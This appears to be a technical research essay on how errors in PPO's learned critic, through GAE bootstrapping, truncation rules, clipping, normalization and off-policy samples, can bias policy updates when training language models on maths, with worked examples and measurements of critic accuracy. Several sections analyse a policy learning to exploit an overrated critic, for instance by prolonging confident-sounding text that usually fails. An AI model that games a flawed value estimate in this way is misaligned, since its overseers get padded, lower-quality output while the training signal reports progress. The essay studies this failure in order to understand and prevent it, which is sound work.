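Suppose the policy is solving a maths problem, and its next token will start either approach R or approach L. Approach R leads to a correct answer 60 percent of the time, and the critic correctly predicts 0.6 throughout. Approach L succeeds only 40 percent of the time, but the critic predicts 0.8 for the first $k$ tokens because the text looks better than it is. After that, the critic detects the flaw and correctly predicts 0.4.

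If the policy picks the two equally often, the fork is worth 0.5. Say the critic predicts this correctly. (Any other prediction would shift both estimates equally.) Choosing L makes the prediction jump by 0.3. After $k$ tokens in which the prediction doesn't change, it falls by 0.4. With lambda at one, both jumps count in full, so the average estimate for L is −0.1, as it should be. With lower lambda, the initial rise still counts in full because it comes with the token itself, but the later fall has a weight of only $\lambda^k$. The average estimate for L is then $0.3 - 0.4\lambda^k$, against 0.1 for R. L is ahead by

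$$\bar A(L) - \bar A(R) = 0.2 - 0.4\,\lambda^k,$$

which is positive once $\lambda^k$ falls below 0.5.

| Lambda | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | −0.18 | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The table shows L's average advantage estimate minus R's, which should be −0.20 everywhere. With lambda at 0.95, PPO starts to favour L when the overrated stretch reaches 14 tokens, about a sentence. With lambda at 0.99, it takes 69 tokens, perhaps a paragraph. With lambda at 1, PPO never favours L. Every positive entry meets the strict test for exploiting the critic, because L has the lower true return but the higher average advantage estimate. A larger batch doesn't correct this and makes PPO move towards L more reliably.

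More generally, if L is truly worse by $d$ and the critic overrates it by $c$ for $k$ tokens, PPO favours L when

$$c\,(1-\lambda^k) > d.$$

If $c$ is smaller than $d$, no lambda can reverse the ranking. A small error can therefore change only a close choice, where the policy loses little by choosing wrongly. For the policy to make a serious mistake, the critic must be badly wrong about one branch relative to the other, over a long enough stretch of text.

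This is a reason to limit what the critic can predict. Qi and colleagues point out that a standard linear output layer can predict values outside the range of possible rewards, and add a function that keeps predictions within that range. In the example, the critic could then overrate L by at most 0.6.

With length-adaptive GAE, whether PPO favours L depends on the share $f$ of the response for which the critic overrates L. If the fork is near the start, the later fall in the critic's prediction has a weight of about $e^{-f/\alpha}$. PPO favours L once the overrated stretch covers 7 percent of the response at an alpha of 0.1, or 35 percent at 0.5. At 1.5 it never favours L, because the observed return always keeps slightly more than half of the weight. That is enough for an error of this size, but if the critic predicted 1.0 for L, PPO would favour L even at an alpha of 1.5 once the stretch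 covered 61 percent of the response.

Bootstrapping also pushes the policy to prolong overrated text. Suppose the policy is partway through the overrated stretch of L and can either move on to the step where the problem shows, or first write $m$ more tokens that keep the critic's prediction at 0.8. The chance of success is 0.4 either way, so the delay doesn't increase the expected reward. But it adds $0.4(1-\lambda^m)$ to the average estimate, so PPO favours it. In a real response, the extra tokens might be a confident restatement of a plan before an attempt that usually fails.

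### Why harmless shaping stops being harmless

Reward shaping theory also leads to this result. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding a difference of potentials, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, to the reward for each move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ does not change which policies are optimal. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. They also showed that, without more knowledge of the problem, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

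In GAE the potential is the critic's prediction, which stays fixed while PPO computes the advantages for a batch. It is harmless at lambda of one, but below that GAE discounts at $\gamma\lambda$, while the added rewards are safe only for a discount of $\gamma$. Splitting the added reward shows the mismatch:

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\lambda\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + \gamma(1-\lambda)\,\Phi(s').$$

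The bracketed term is a proper difference of potentials for the steeper discount, so it cancels. The other term remains as a real reward, at every step, for reaching a state where the critic's prediction is high.

The steeper discount cuts off most of the reward that arrives late, but if the critic is exact, the remainder replaces on average exactly what was lost. Schulman and colleagues describe this with a response function, which measures how much an action changes the expected reward $l$ steps later. In the original problem, an action may affect the reward only hundreds of tokens later. After shaping with the exact value function, the whole effect on expected reward arrives at $l = 0$, so a steeper discount removes only noise. If the critic is wrong, some of the effect still comes later, like the fall of 0.4 in approach L, and the discount removes part of that too.

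Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use the same construction deliberately. Their method gives an agent a heuristic $h$, a guess at how good each state is, and then has it solve a modified problem with a discount of $\lambda\gamma$ and the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\big].$$

When the critic replaces $h$, GAE estimates advantages in exactly this modified problem. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the modification gives the agent an incentive to do well according to the heuristic instead of the original long-term return. They therefore raise lambda as training proceeds.

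They illustrate the drawback with a chain of ten states, where the agent can move left or right. The best policy always moves right, which means accepting a penalty first and passing up a small reward nearby on the left. They first used the value function of a short-sighted policy as a bad heuristic. With lambda at 0.5, the agent solving the modified problem didn't learn the best policy, though it is guaranteed to as lambda approaches one. They then tried the value function of a policy that moves at random. This policy does even worse from the starting state, but its values rise and fall along the chain in roughly the same pattern as the best possible values. With this heuristic, the agent found the best policy at a lambda of 0.5 or less. According to the error formula, a heuristic can be far too low and still guide the agent well, because its effect depends on how its errors differ between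 the states that different actions lead to.

Their bad heuristic was also a perfectly accurate description of a poor policy. Similarly, if a PPO critic stopped learning early in training, its predictions might have been right for the policy at that time, but they would become errors as the policy changed. PPO normally retrains its critic in every round, so the error may not last.

### When retraining removes the error

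In the fork example, with lambda at 0.95 and an overrated stretch of 100 tokens, PPO makes L more likely, so the next batch contains more responses that take L. Those responses succeed 40 percent of the time. If PPO trains the critic on observed returns, the targets average 0.4 at states where the critic predicts 0.8, which lowers its predictions there. Once the error falls below about 0.2, PPO starts to favour R again. If each round of training removed a tenth of the remaining error, reaching that point would take seven rounds.

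In this way, exploiting the critic produces the data that corrects it. *DisCor* (2020) calls this corrective feedback in its study of Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the values of actions. According to *DisCor*, ordinary supervised learning has this feedback, but methods that learn from their own predictions can lack it. Training a critic on observed returns is ordinary supervised learning, so the critic gets this feedback. Reward models in RLHF usually don't get it during a run, because people don't rate the new responses as the policy changes.

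Critic error may still do lasting harm to the policy. If PPO makes R very rare before the critic improves, the policy will seldom sample R afterwards, so recovery can be slow, just as it is in a bandit after an early commitment to a worse arm.

### When the error survives

Many PPO implementations do not train the critic on observed returns. As Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO for LLM Reasoning Enhancement*, explains, they build a target from the critic's own current estimates:

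$$\hat V_t = \hat A_t + V_\phi(s_t).$$

Adding the prediction back removes the baseline error $-e(s_t)$, but the sum over later errors remains in the critic's target. In the 100-token stretch, the first overrated state is followed by 99 more. Its target averages about 0.798, although its true value is 0.4. The critic predicts 0.8 there, so training barely corrects the error.

Only near the end of the stretch do the targets include enough correct predictions to bring the critic down, so the correction has to work its way back. If the same states came up in every round and the critic fitted its targets perfectly, the correction would still move back by only about $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens per round. At a lambda of 0.95 that is 20 tokens, so it would take about five rounds to get through 100 tokens and 50 rounds to get through 1,000. With observed returns as targets, a perfect fit would fix the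 whole stretch in one round. (Real critics generalise between states, which can make the correction faster or slower.)

*DisCor* describes a related failure in a problem shaped like a tree. The errors arise at the leaves, but the algorithm samples each leaf less often than the nodes above it, whose targets depend on the leaves' values. The upper nodes therefore keep learning from wrong targets. Responses to a prompt also form a tree, since many share their first few tokens while almost every later state occurs only once. Here too, early states depend on rarely visited later ones. The comparison is imperfect because *DisCor* studies Q-learning, which takes the best available action in its targets. This adds a tendency to overestimate that PPO's critic doesn't have.

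Explained variance, the usual check on a critic, can miss this kind of error. It measures the share of the variation in a target that the critic's predictions account for, and a value close to one normally means a good fit. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, with a lambda of 0.99 for both the policy's advantages and the critic's targets. The explained variance quickly approached one, but the policy's training remained unstable. The critic's targets consisted largely of its own earlier predictions, so the high value was weak evidence that it predicted actual returns well. Retraining can therefore look successful without making the critic accurate. The result doesn't show that the policy exploited the remaining errors, since instability can have other causes.

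The remedy is to set lambda to one for the critic's targets only, as *S3AC* does. If the only reward comes at the end, each target is then the final reward. Its average is the true value of the state, whatever the critic currently predicts. How much this matters may depend on the task. Schulman and colleagues trained their critics on observed returns for simulated robots and noticed no difference in performance when they tried bootstrapped targets instead.

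Even when the critic trains on observed returns, it has to learn faster than the policy changes. If PPO updates the critic in small steps and the policy in large ones, the policy can move on to another overrated kind of text before the critic has corrected its error on the first. If the policy seldom samples a branch, the critic has little data to learn from there, but PPO also rarely reinforces that branch, so both exploitation and correction are slow.

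The problem is harder when the critic can't distinguish good text from bad. If it only confuses L with R, it gives both the same prediction, between 0.4 and 0.6, and L's lead over R is $-0.2\lambda^k$. Bootstrapping then weakens the preference for R, perhaps to almost nothing, but can't reverse it. The preference can reverse only if L resembles text that earns more than R. Suppose the critic can't distinguish L from correct solutions to other problems that succeed 90 percent of the time. It predicts the group's average, which is close to 0.9 as long as L is a small part of the group. The average falls as the policy uses L more, but if the overrated stretch is long, PPO favours L until L makes up 60 percent of the group. Fresh data and a fast critic don't prevent this, because the critic already predicts as well as it can.

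### A critic that can be wrong without misleading the policy

There is one kind of learned value function whose errors leave the expected update exact even though its predictions replace the return. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved this for a function $f_w(s,a)$ with weights $w$ that approximates the true return after an action. It has to meet two conditions. Its gradient must match the policy's score,

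$$\nabla_w f_w(s,a) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

and its weights must have settled at a point where further training on unbiased estimates of the return, sampled from the current policy, no longer changes them on average. That second condition means that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - f_w(s,a))\,\nabla_w f_w(s,a)\big] = 0.$$

Replacing the gradient of $f_w$ with the score gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - f_w(s,a))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = 0.$$

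The expression on the left is the error that using $f_w$ in place of the true return introduces into the policy gradient. So $f_w$ can still be wrong at many states, but its errors average to zero in every direction the policy's parameters can move. Sutton and colleagues call such a function compatible with the policy.

Suppose a policy visits two states equally often, chooses between the same two tokens in each, and has a single parameter that sets the difference between their logits in both states. The better token is worth 1.0 more than the other in the first state and 0.2 more in the second. A compatible function also has only one weight here, so its best fit predicts a difference of 0.6 in both states, which is off by 0.4 in each. But the policy can't raise the better token's probability in one state without raising it in the other, so its update depends only on the average difference,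 which the compatible function predicts correctly.

PPO's critic doesn't meet these conditions. It predicts the value of a state and takes no action as input, whereas $f_w$ has to compare actions within a state. A compatible function's predictions average to zero over the actions in each state, so Sutton and colleagues suggest treating it as an estimate of the advantage. A compatible function also needs one weight per policy parameter, which means billions for a language model. In a footnote crediting Tsitsiklis, they add that only a function that is linear in the policy's scores may be able to meet the first condition, in which case a large neural network trained separately from the policy would not qualify.

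The proof also assumes that the training targets are unbiased estimates of the return, such as the observed return itself. A compatible function fitted to GAE estimates with lambda below one learns whatever part of the critic's error the policy can respond to, and this reintroduces the bias.

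## Where PPO code departs from the proof even at lambda of one

The proof that a baseline cannot bias the update covers a single gradient step on complete, freshly sampled responses with unaltered advantages. Real PPO programs take several steps on each batch, rescale the advantages, cut off long responses and sometimes train on old samples. Most of these departures let critic error bias the average update even when lambda is one. The bias is exploitation only if the update favours some text because the critic overrates it. One textbook rule for cut-off responses has that effect because it uses the critic's prediction in place of the missing end.

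### Responses cut off at the length limit

Training programs cap the length of a response. If a response reaches the cap before any reward has arrived, its estimated return under the textbook rule that Shen and colleagues give is just the critic's prediction at the point where the response was cut off.

Suppose responses that are unfinished at the cap would earn 0.2 on average if the policy could continue, but the critic predicts 0.6. PPO then credits the policy with 0.4 too much for running to the cap. If the policy could instead have stopped and given an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, PPO favours running on, because it values that at 0.6 rather than 0.2. This meets the strict test for exploiting the critic. If the same cap applies when people use the model, an unfinished response is worth nothing to them, and the whole 0.6 is an overestimate.

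Retraining helps less here than in the fork example, because no response continues past the cap and the program never receives the reward that the critic is predicting. If the critic trains on the same filled-in returns, its target at the cut is its own prediction, which is also the target for every earlier state in that response. The critic can correct this prediction only by generalising from responses that finish shortly before the cap, and these become rarer as the policy learns to produce longer responses.

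The rule makes sense for a simulated robot that could have kept walking when the program stopped it, but less for a maths response that ends without an answer. In the equations of Qi and colleagues, the value after the last token is always zero and the response receives only its score. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's library for training language models, also places the score at the last token and describes no step in which the critic estimates missing reward. Its example configuration penalises overlong responses, with a buffer of 2,048 tokens and a maximum length of 14,336. With these choices, a response that runs to the maximum length earns less reward, and the critic can't make up the difference.

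Some programs leave truncated responses out of the update instead. NVIDIA offers this as an option called overlong filtering, which the example configuration turns off. Filtering stops the critic from supplying a return but breaks the proof, because whether a token is included in the update depends on what came after it.

For example, suppose two tokens are equally likely. After token *a*, half of the responses hit the cap and drop out, while after token *b* they all finish. Suppose also that finished responses earn the state's true value on average after either token, and that the critic overrates the state by 0.4. Each finished response then gives its token an extra −0.4. Token *b* always receives this, but *a* receives it only half the time, for an average of −0.2, so PPO favours *a*. If the critic underrated the state by 0.4, PPO would favour *b*. Critic error can therefore push the policy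 towards long responses, but this depends on the error at the state where the policy chooses the token, so the policy gains nothing by reaching text that the critic overrates.

### Clipping depends on the sign of the estimate

Whether PPO clips a token depends on how far the token's probability has moved since sampling and on the sign of its advantage estimate. With the usual limit of 0.2, the rule works like this:

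| Current probability divided by probability at sampling | Positive estimate | Negative estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.2 | No push | Push down |
| From 0.8 to 1.2 | Push up | Push down |
| Below 0.8 | Push up | No push |

The critic's error cancels out of the average gradient only if the average includes every token's contribution. Clipping removes some of these contributions, and the critic's error affects which ones because it can flip the sign of a token's advantage estimate.

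Suppose a token has a ratio of 1.3 and a true advantage of +0.1. With the correct baseline, the clip blocks the update because the ratio is already above the upper limit. If the critic's baseline is too high by 0.3, the advantage estimate becomes −0.2. The clip doesn't apply to a negative estimate at this ratio, so PPO lowers the token's probability even though the token was better than average.

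This can't happen on the first step after sampling, when every ratio is one. It becomes possible on later steps, and most programs take several before sampling again. Qi and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 responses into four parts and take one step on each. NVIDIA's example makes four passes over every batch, reusing the same advantage estimates each time.

A short calculation shows which way the bias points. PPO averages over tokens from the sampling policy, but the ratio in its objective makes each token's average push proportional to $\nabla\pi(a \mid s)$, the gradient of its current probability. If $C$ is the set of tokens that the clip removes, a baseline error of $e$ contributes

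$$-e\sum_{a \notin C} \nabla \pi(a \mid s) \;=\; e\,\nabla \sum_{a \in C}\pi(a \mid s),$$

because all the probabilities together add up to one. When $e$ is positive and large enough to make every estimate negative, $C$ contains the tokens that have fallen below the lower limit, and this term raises them again. When $e$ is negative and large enough to make every estimate positive, $C$ contains the tokens that have risen above the upper limit, and the term lowers them. In both cases, the critic error pulls the policy back towards where it was at sampling time.

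Smaller errors flip the sign only of advantage estimates that were close to zero, so the effect is less uniform. The critic's predictions for later states still don't contribute to it. With clipping, a bad baseline can slow the policy's learning or undo part of a good update, but it doesn't reward the policy for writing text that the critic overrates.

Clipping also treats common and rare tokens differently. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, whereas one at 0.5 can rise to 0.6. A token at 0.9 can never reach the limit, because its probability would have to be 1.08. Qi and colleagues replace this rule with one that limits the absolute change in probability. Their runs with lambda at one collapsed under the ordinary rule but not under the new one.

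### Can clipping alone teach a policy?

If a critic's errors randomly flip the signs of advantage estimates, those estimates are partly noise. If clipping could turn that noise into updates with a consistent direction, critic error might steer the policy even when lambda is one. A dispute over training on random rewards is relevant here, although the experiments used GRPO, which has no critic.

The dispute began when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a reward decided by a coin flip. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 points when they rewarded particular wrong answers. Models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families mostly did not improve with such rewards, and some got worse.

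The Qwen model's existing abilities are part of the explanation. It often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9 percent of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0 percent of those without. During training on spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 percent, so the model may have improved by using a habit from its earlier training more often.

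It is less clear why a random reward should strengthen that habit. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, from June 2025. In the February 2026 revision, they attribute the effect to clipping, which they say can amplify behaviour that was already likely, even without an informative reward. They argue that random rewards push token probabilities up and down equally often, but the clip stops rare tokens early and leaves common ones more room to rise.

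Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* by training the same model with coin-flip rewards and mostly the same settings, several times each with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The clip was active on at most 0.2 percent of tokens at any point. They concluded that clipping does not provide a useful learning signal.

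They also offer a weaker, mathematical argument. For their settings, they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But this comparison ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is positive as often as negative, so it averages out over many updates. A small correction could still add up if it kept the same direction. The runs without clipping are much better evidence, because the improvement appeared even with no correction.

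Chen and colleagues found that clipping did have a consistent effect on the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads probability over more responses. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and could rise without it. Accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds, so they found no fixed link between entropy and accuracy. On a harder set of training problems, the Qwen model's accuracy fluctuated without much improvement, which suggests that concentrating on likely responses helps only if those responses tend to be right.

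Even without clipping, random advantages can change entropy on average, because a finite step in the logits changes the probabilities nonlinearly. For a choice between two tokens, Chen and colleagues calculate that entropy falls if the first token's probability is between about 0.18 and 0.82, and rises outside that range. The effect grows with the square of the step size. A noisy baseline could presumably have a similar effect, which the proof misses because it considers only the average gradient, not the average result of a finite step.

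Other replies question whether random rewards teach anything. As Chen and colleagues report, Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains to heuristics in the algorithm and artefacts of the evaluation, and in their own experiments random rewards didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination. The Qwen model may have seen the benchmark's problems before, in which case training would bring out memorised answers. Its experiments included random rewards, a reward that inverted correctness, and a reward for matching the model's most frequent wrong answer.

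Chen and colleagues reject contamination as the full explanation, partly because a distilled Llama model also improved. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. But they note that the models it derives from show contamination on MATH-500, so its improvement can't rule contamination out. A smaller Qwen-Math model, possibly contaminated too, gained much less, which better supports their view that contamination alone isn't enough.

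Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. In a group of $G$ responses, $n_c$ of them correct, they compare the total advantage that correct responses would receive under accurate rewards with what they receive under random ones. The average loss is

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G},$$

which becomes small when almost all responses are correct. However, this is exactly the total that accurate rewards would have given them, so under random rewards the correct responses receive an average advantage of zero. That can explain why strong models are more stable. It doesn't explain why they improve.

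The source of the gains is therefore still unknown, but it seems doubtful that clipping alone produces them, since they also appear without it. Clipping can make a policy more or less varied even when the advantages carry no information, but there is little evidence that it can turn a critic's random sign errors into a specific behaviour.

### Normalized advantages and rescaled gradients

Many PPO programs normalize the advantages in each batch. They subtract the batch mean $\bar A$ and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_A$:

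$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \bar A}{\sigma_A}.$$

Subtracting the mean advantage from each advantage acts as another baseline. In a large batch, the mean hardly depends on any single token, so the resulting bias is negligible. The subtraction can also help by removing the error when the critic overrates every state by the same amount. Qi and colleagues object that it can turn a small positive advantage negative. Like any other baseline error, this doesn't matter on average on the first gradient step, but it can matter on later steps because clipping depends on the advantage's sign.

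Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation changes the size of the update. Suppose the true advantages in a batch have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the critic's errors are uncorrelated with them and have a standard deviation of 0.4. The combined standard deviation is 0.5, so the useful part of the normalized advantages is 60 percent as large as it would be with an accurate critic.

The effect is worse when the policy has almost nothing left to learn. If it answers every training problem correctly, every return is 1 and every true advantage is zero, but the critic's predictions could still scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Normalization multiplies these errors by 100, so PPO makes full-sized updates that consist entirely of critic error. Qi and colleagues consider this a fundamental flaw and use raw advantages instead, which shrink as the policy approaches the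 best it can do.

The amplified error still averages to zero at each state, so it makes the policy drift randomly rather than towards text the critic overrates. The standard deviation also varies from batch to batch, so the average update is not exactly proportional to the true gradient, but this doesn't make critic error push the policy in any particular direction.

The optimizer can also bias the update. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. The effect is easy to see in an extreme version that keeps only the sign of each gradient. Suppose the policy chooses a good token, worth 1, with probability 0.9 and a bad token, worth 0, with probability 0.1. With a baseline of 5, the update is −0.4 after the good token and +4.5 after the bad one. The average is +0.09, which correctly favours the good token.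 If the optimizer keeps only the signs, nine in ten updates are −1 and the average is −0.8, which favours the bad token.

With a baseline far below both rewards, the same optimizer would favour the good token, but only because it is the more common one. In this extreme case, overestimates push the policy towards rare tokens and underestimates towards common ones, regardless of their reward. This effect is much weaker with Adam in practice, because each gradient averages over many tokens and the running average changes slowly. Noise from the critic then mostly shortens the steps. The direction of the remaining bias depends on how often the policy samples each token, not on what the critic predicts for the text that follows.

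### Training on old samples

When a program reuses samples after the policy has changed, the probabilities in the proof no longer match. The average now runs over tokens from an older policy $\mu$, while the scores belong to the current policy $\pi$. PPO's ratio repairs this for the baseline. Each token counts in proportion to its current probability divided by its old one, which brings back the sum over $\pi$, and the baseline cancels again. (The return after the token still comes from the older policy. That is a separate error, in which the critic has no part.)

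If a program omits the ratio, a baseline error $e$ at one state contributes

$$-e\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)\big] = e\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the current policy has moved from the older one. An overestimate therefore pushes the policy further from the older policy, and an underestimate pulls it back. Suppose the older policy gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the current one gives the first token 0.8. A baseline that is too high by 1 adds a push of 0.3 towards the first token. If the policy had moved to 0.2 instead, the same error would push it by 0.3 towards the second. The critic error exaggerates whatever change has already taken place. With the ratio, both pushes are zero.

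Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where such training ends. They studied REINFORCE on samples from a fixed older policy without any ratio, using the same baseline $V$ for every response. Everything depends on whether $V$ is below the older policy's average reward, $V^\mu$. If it is, training converges to a policy that does at least as well as the older one and still gives some probability to many responses. Once the baseline reaches $V^\mu$, the final policy typically puts all its probability on the single response with the largest value of

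$$\mu(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$. This can be a common, mediocre response instead of a rare, excellent one. For example, let the older policy produce response A 60 percent of the time, with a reward of 0.7, B 10 percent of the time, with a reward of 1, and C the rest of the time, with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.52. With that as the baseline, A scores 0.108 and B only 0.048, so the policy ends up always choosing A. With a baseline of 0, it ends up choosing A about 81 percent of the time and B about 19 percent. If the program then draws fresh samples from this policy and repeats the process, B gains on A every time and overtakes it in the sixth round.

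Arnal and colleagues found the same sharp change when training language models. They trained Llama 8B on maths problems with rewards of 1 and −1, using the mean reward of eight responses as the baseline and refreshing the older policy only every 250 steps. All seven runs with this baseline eventually collapsed, while seven runs with the baseline lowered by 0.1 were more stable. The baseline in the failed runs was not an overestimate, so a more accurate critic would not have prevented the collapse. They also warn that a very low baseline makes learning slow.

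Several other papers explain why a lower baseline helps. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that a lower baseline pulls the policy towards the one that produced the samples, and that this pull disappears when the two policies are the same. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise treats lowering the baseline as adding a term that makes the policy imitate its older responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets a lower baseline as pessimism, in which the policy trains against the least favourable reward model that still fits the data. This guards against overestimated rewards. In all three accounts, the baseline determines how closely the policy stays to old samples, and none describes a policy that gains by reaching states with inflated predictions.

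PPO programs usually include the ratio, so they are much less exposed than the method in these experiments. NVIDIA's library can generate responses while training is still running, but it then requires an importance-sampling correction, which weights samples by such ratios. The guide recommends samples no more than one policy version old and warns that older ones "increase off-policy bias in GAE". The guide's example also bootstraps, because it sets lambda to 0.95.

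Even fresh samples can be slightly off-policy, because the text-generation and training software may calculate different probabilities for the same token. NVIDIA's library records this mismatch and can exclude responses where it is large. Programs clip or cap the probability ratios to keep rare tokens from dominating an update, but this brings back part of the baseline term.

### A critic that has already read the token

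A language model's output at each position depends on all the text up to and including that position. The critic's prediction for the state before a token must therefore come from the position just before it. If a program reads the prediction one position too late, the baseline depends on the token that PPO is judging. At lambda of one, the estimate becomes

$$\hat A_t = G_t - V_\phi(s_{t+1}).$$

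Because the token fully determines the next state, the expected return after a token that brings no reward is the true value of the next state, and the average estimate is $-e(s_{t+1})$. If the critic were exact, every token before the last would have an average advantage of zero, and the policy would have almost nothing to learn from. With an inexact critic, PPO learns mainly from the critic's errors and favours tokens that lead to text the critic *underrates*.

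In the earlier fork example, where approach L succeeds 40 percent of the time and R 60 percent, suppose the critic predicts 0.3 after L and correctly predicts 0.6 after R. The average advantage estimate is then 0.1 for L and 0 for R, so PPO favours the worse approach. This severe bias comes entirely from critic error, but it pushes the policy away from text the critic overrates. It would also fade as the critic improved, so in practice the mistake might look like a run that barely learns.

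There seems to be no published report of this exact slip in a language-model library. The closest documented cases involve baselines that deliberately depend on the action, with a correction that is supposed to keep the update unbiased. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined the code behind several such methods and found that subtle implementation decisions had broken the proof's conditions and introduced bias. The methods worked because they accepted this bias in exchange for lower variance. One implementation for continuous control had two critical faults, and once the researchers fixed them, it did no better than an ordinary baseline.

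Information about the token can also leak into the baseline through the critic's training. NVIDIA's library updates the critic before the policy, which Schulman and colleagues warned against, but it computes the advantages before either update and keeps them fixed. Training the critic on a batch therefore can't affect that batch's advantages. A program that stored responses, trained the critic on them and then recomputed their values would lose this protection.

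### Layers shared by the policy and the critic

To save memory, a program can use one network for the policy and the critic, with one output layer for token probabilities and another for the value. The 2017 paper that introduced PPO describes a combined loss for this design, which adds the critic's squared prediction error to the policy's objective. Training the critic then changes the shared layers and therefore the policy's probabilities, so critic error affects the policy without passing through the advantage estimate. This happens at any lambda, and the proof doesn't cover it because the proof only concerns the gradient of the policy's own objective.

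The interference can be strong when the critic is badly wrong, since the gradient of a squared error grows with the error. It can damage the policy, or help it if both tasks benefit from the same features. But the critic's loss treats the sampled text as fixed and only moves the predictions for that text towards their targets. It doesn't reward producing text with a high prediction, so any change it causes in the policy's behaviour is a side effect.

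Separate networks avoid the problem. NVIDIA's critic has the same architecture as the policy and can start from the same weights, but it has its own loss and optimizer, so the two models then change independently. Qi and colleagues also use a learning rate ten times higher for the critic than for the policy.

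## Measurements of critic accuracy and of gradient bias

How much bootstrapping can mislead a policy depends on how wrong the critic is and whether its errors differ between the continuations the policy can choose. Critics for language models are rather inaccurate. There is also direct evidence that critic error turns the policy gradient away from its true direction, but it comes from small simulated control tasks.

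### How far off the predictions are

Nobody can calculate the true value of a half-finished solution, so Shan and colleagues estimated it by brute force. They had Qwen3-8B-Base write one response to each of 1,024 maths problems and split the responses at natural breaks, which gave them 14,190 partial solutions. The model then finished each of these 16 times, and the share of correct answers served as the true value. (Doing this during training is possible but expensive. They estimate that a method with four continuations per break costs 4.3 times as much per round as PPO.)

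One study trained standard critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on observed returns from a fixed policy, so the values the critics had to learn did not change during training. The training was tuned for each size and repeated with ten random seeds. The large critics were about as inaccurate as the small ones, and at every size the error varied sharply from seed to seed.

In one of their comparisons, a standard critic had a mean squared error of 0.067, or a typical error of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this is noise in the estimated true values, since a share based on 16 continuations has a variance of up to 0.016. Subtracting that maximum from the mean squared error still leaves a typical error of about 0.23. In the earlier example, approach L was truly worse than R by 0.2, so errors of this size could reverse the ranking if they affected only one branch and lasted long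 enough.

Shan and colleagues think that standard critics are inaccurate partly because they compute a value in one pass through a fixed number of layers, while working out whether a partial solution will succeed may take many steps in sequence. They cite a theoretical result that, under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, no network of this kind can represent certain value functions, however many parameters it has. The result is consistent with the flat error across sizes, but it concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't prove that maths problems are hard for the same reason.

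Their alternative is a critic that reasons in writing before it gives a score from 0 to 10. Its error was lower at every model size, fell as size increased, and varied less between seeds. In the comparison above, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.067 to 0.053, so its typical error was still about 0.23 before any correction for noise.

Predicting values accurately takes more than general reasoning ability, because a value is the chance that one particular policy will succeed. When Shan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to predict the same values, its mean squared error was 0.164. Telling GPT-5 the policy's size and average success rate reduced the error to 0.129, still far above the 0.051 of their trained 8-billion-parameter reasoning critic.

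They also tested the critics on other problem sets without retraining them. On MATH-500, the standard critic's error roughly doubled to 0.131, while the reasoning critic's rose to 0.080. The standard critic's error didn't rise on the AIME 2024 contest, where it was only 0.052, perhaps because the policy solves so few of those problems that predicting a low value is usually about right. Critics face a similar shift during PPO training, because the policy drifts away from the text they have learned from, although PPO keeps retraining them.

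### Choosing between next steps

A critic can misjudge the value of a problem and still compare two ways of continuing correctly. Shan and colleagues also tested this comparison, which matters most for bootstrapping. They sampled eight possible next segments for each of 1,024 problems, estimated each segment's value from 32 continuations, and counted how often a critic gave its highest prediction to the segment with the highest estimated value.

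| Number of candidates | Random choice | Standard critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

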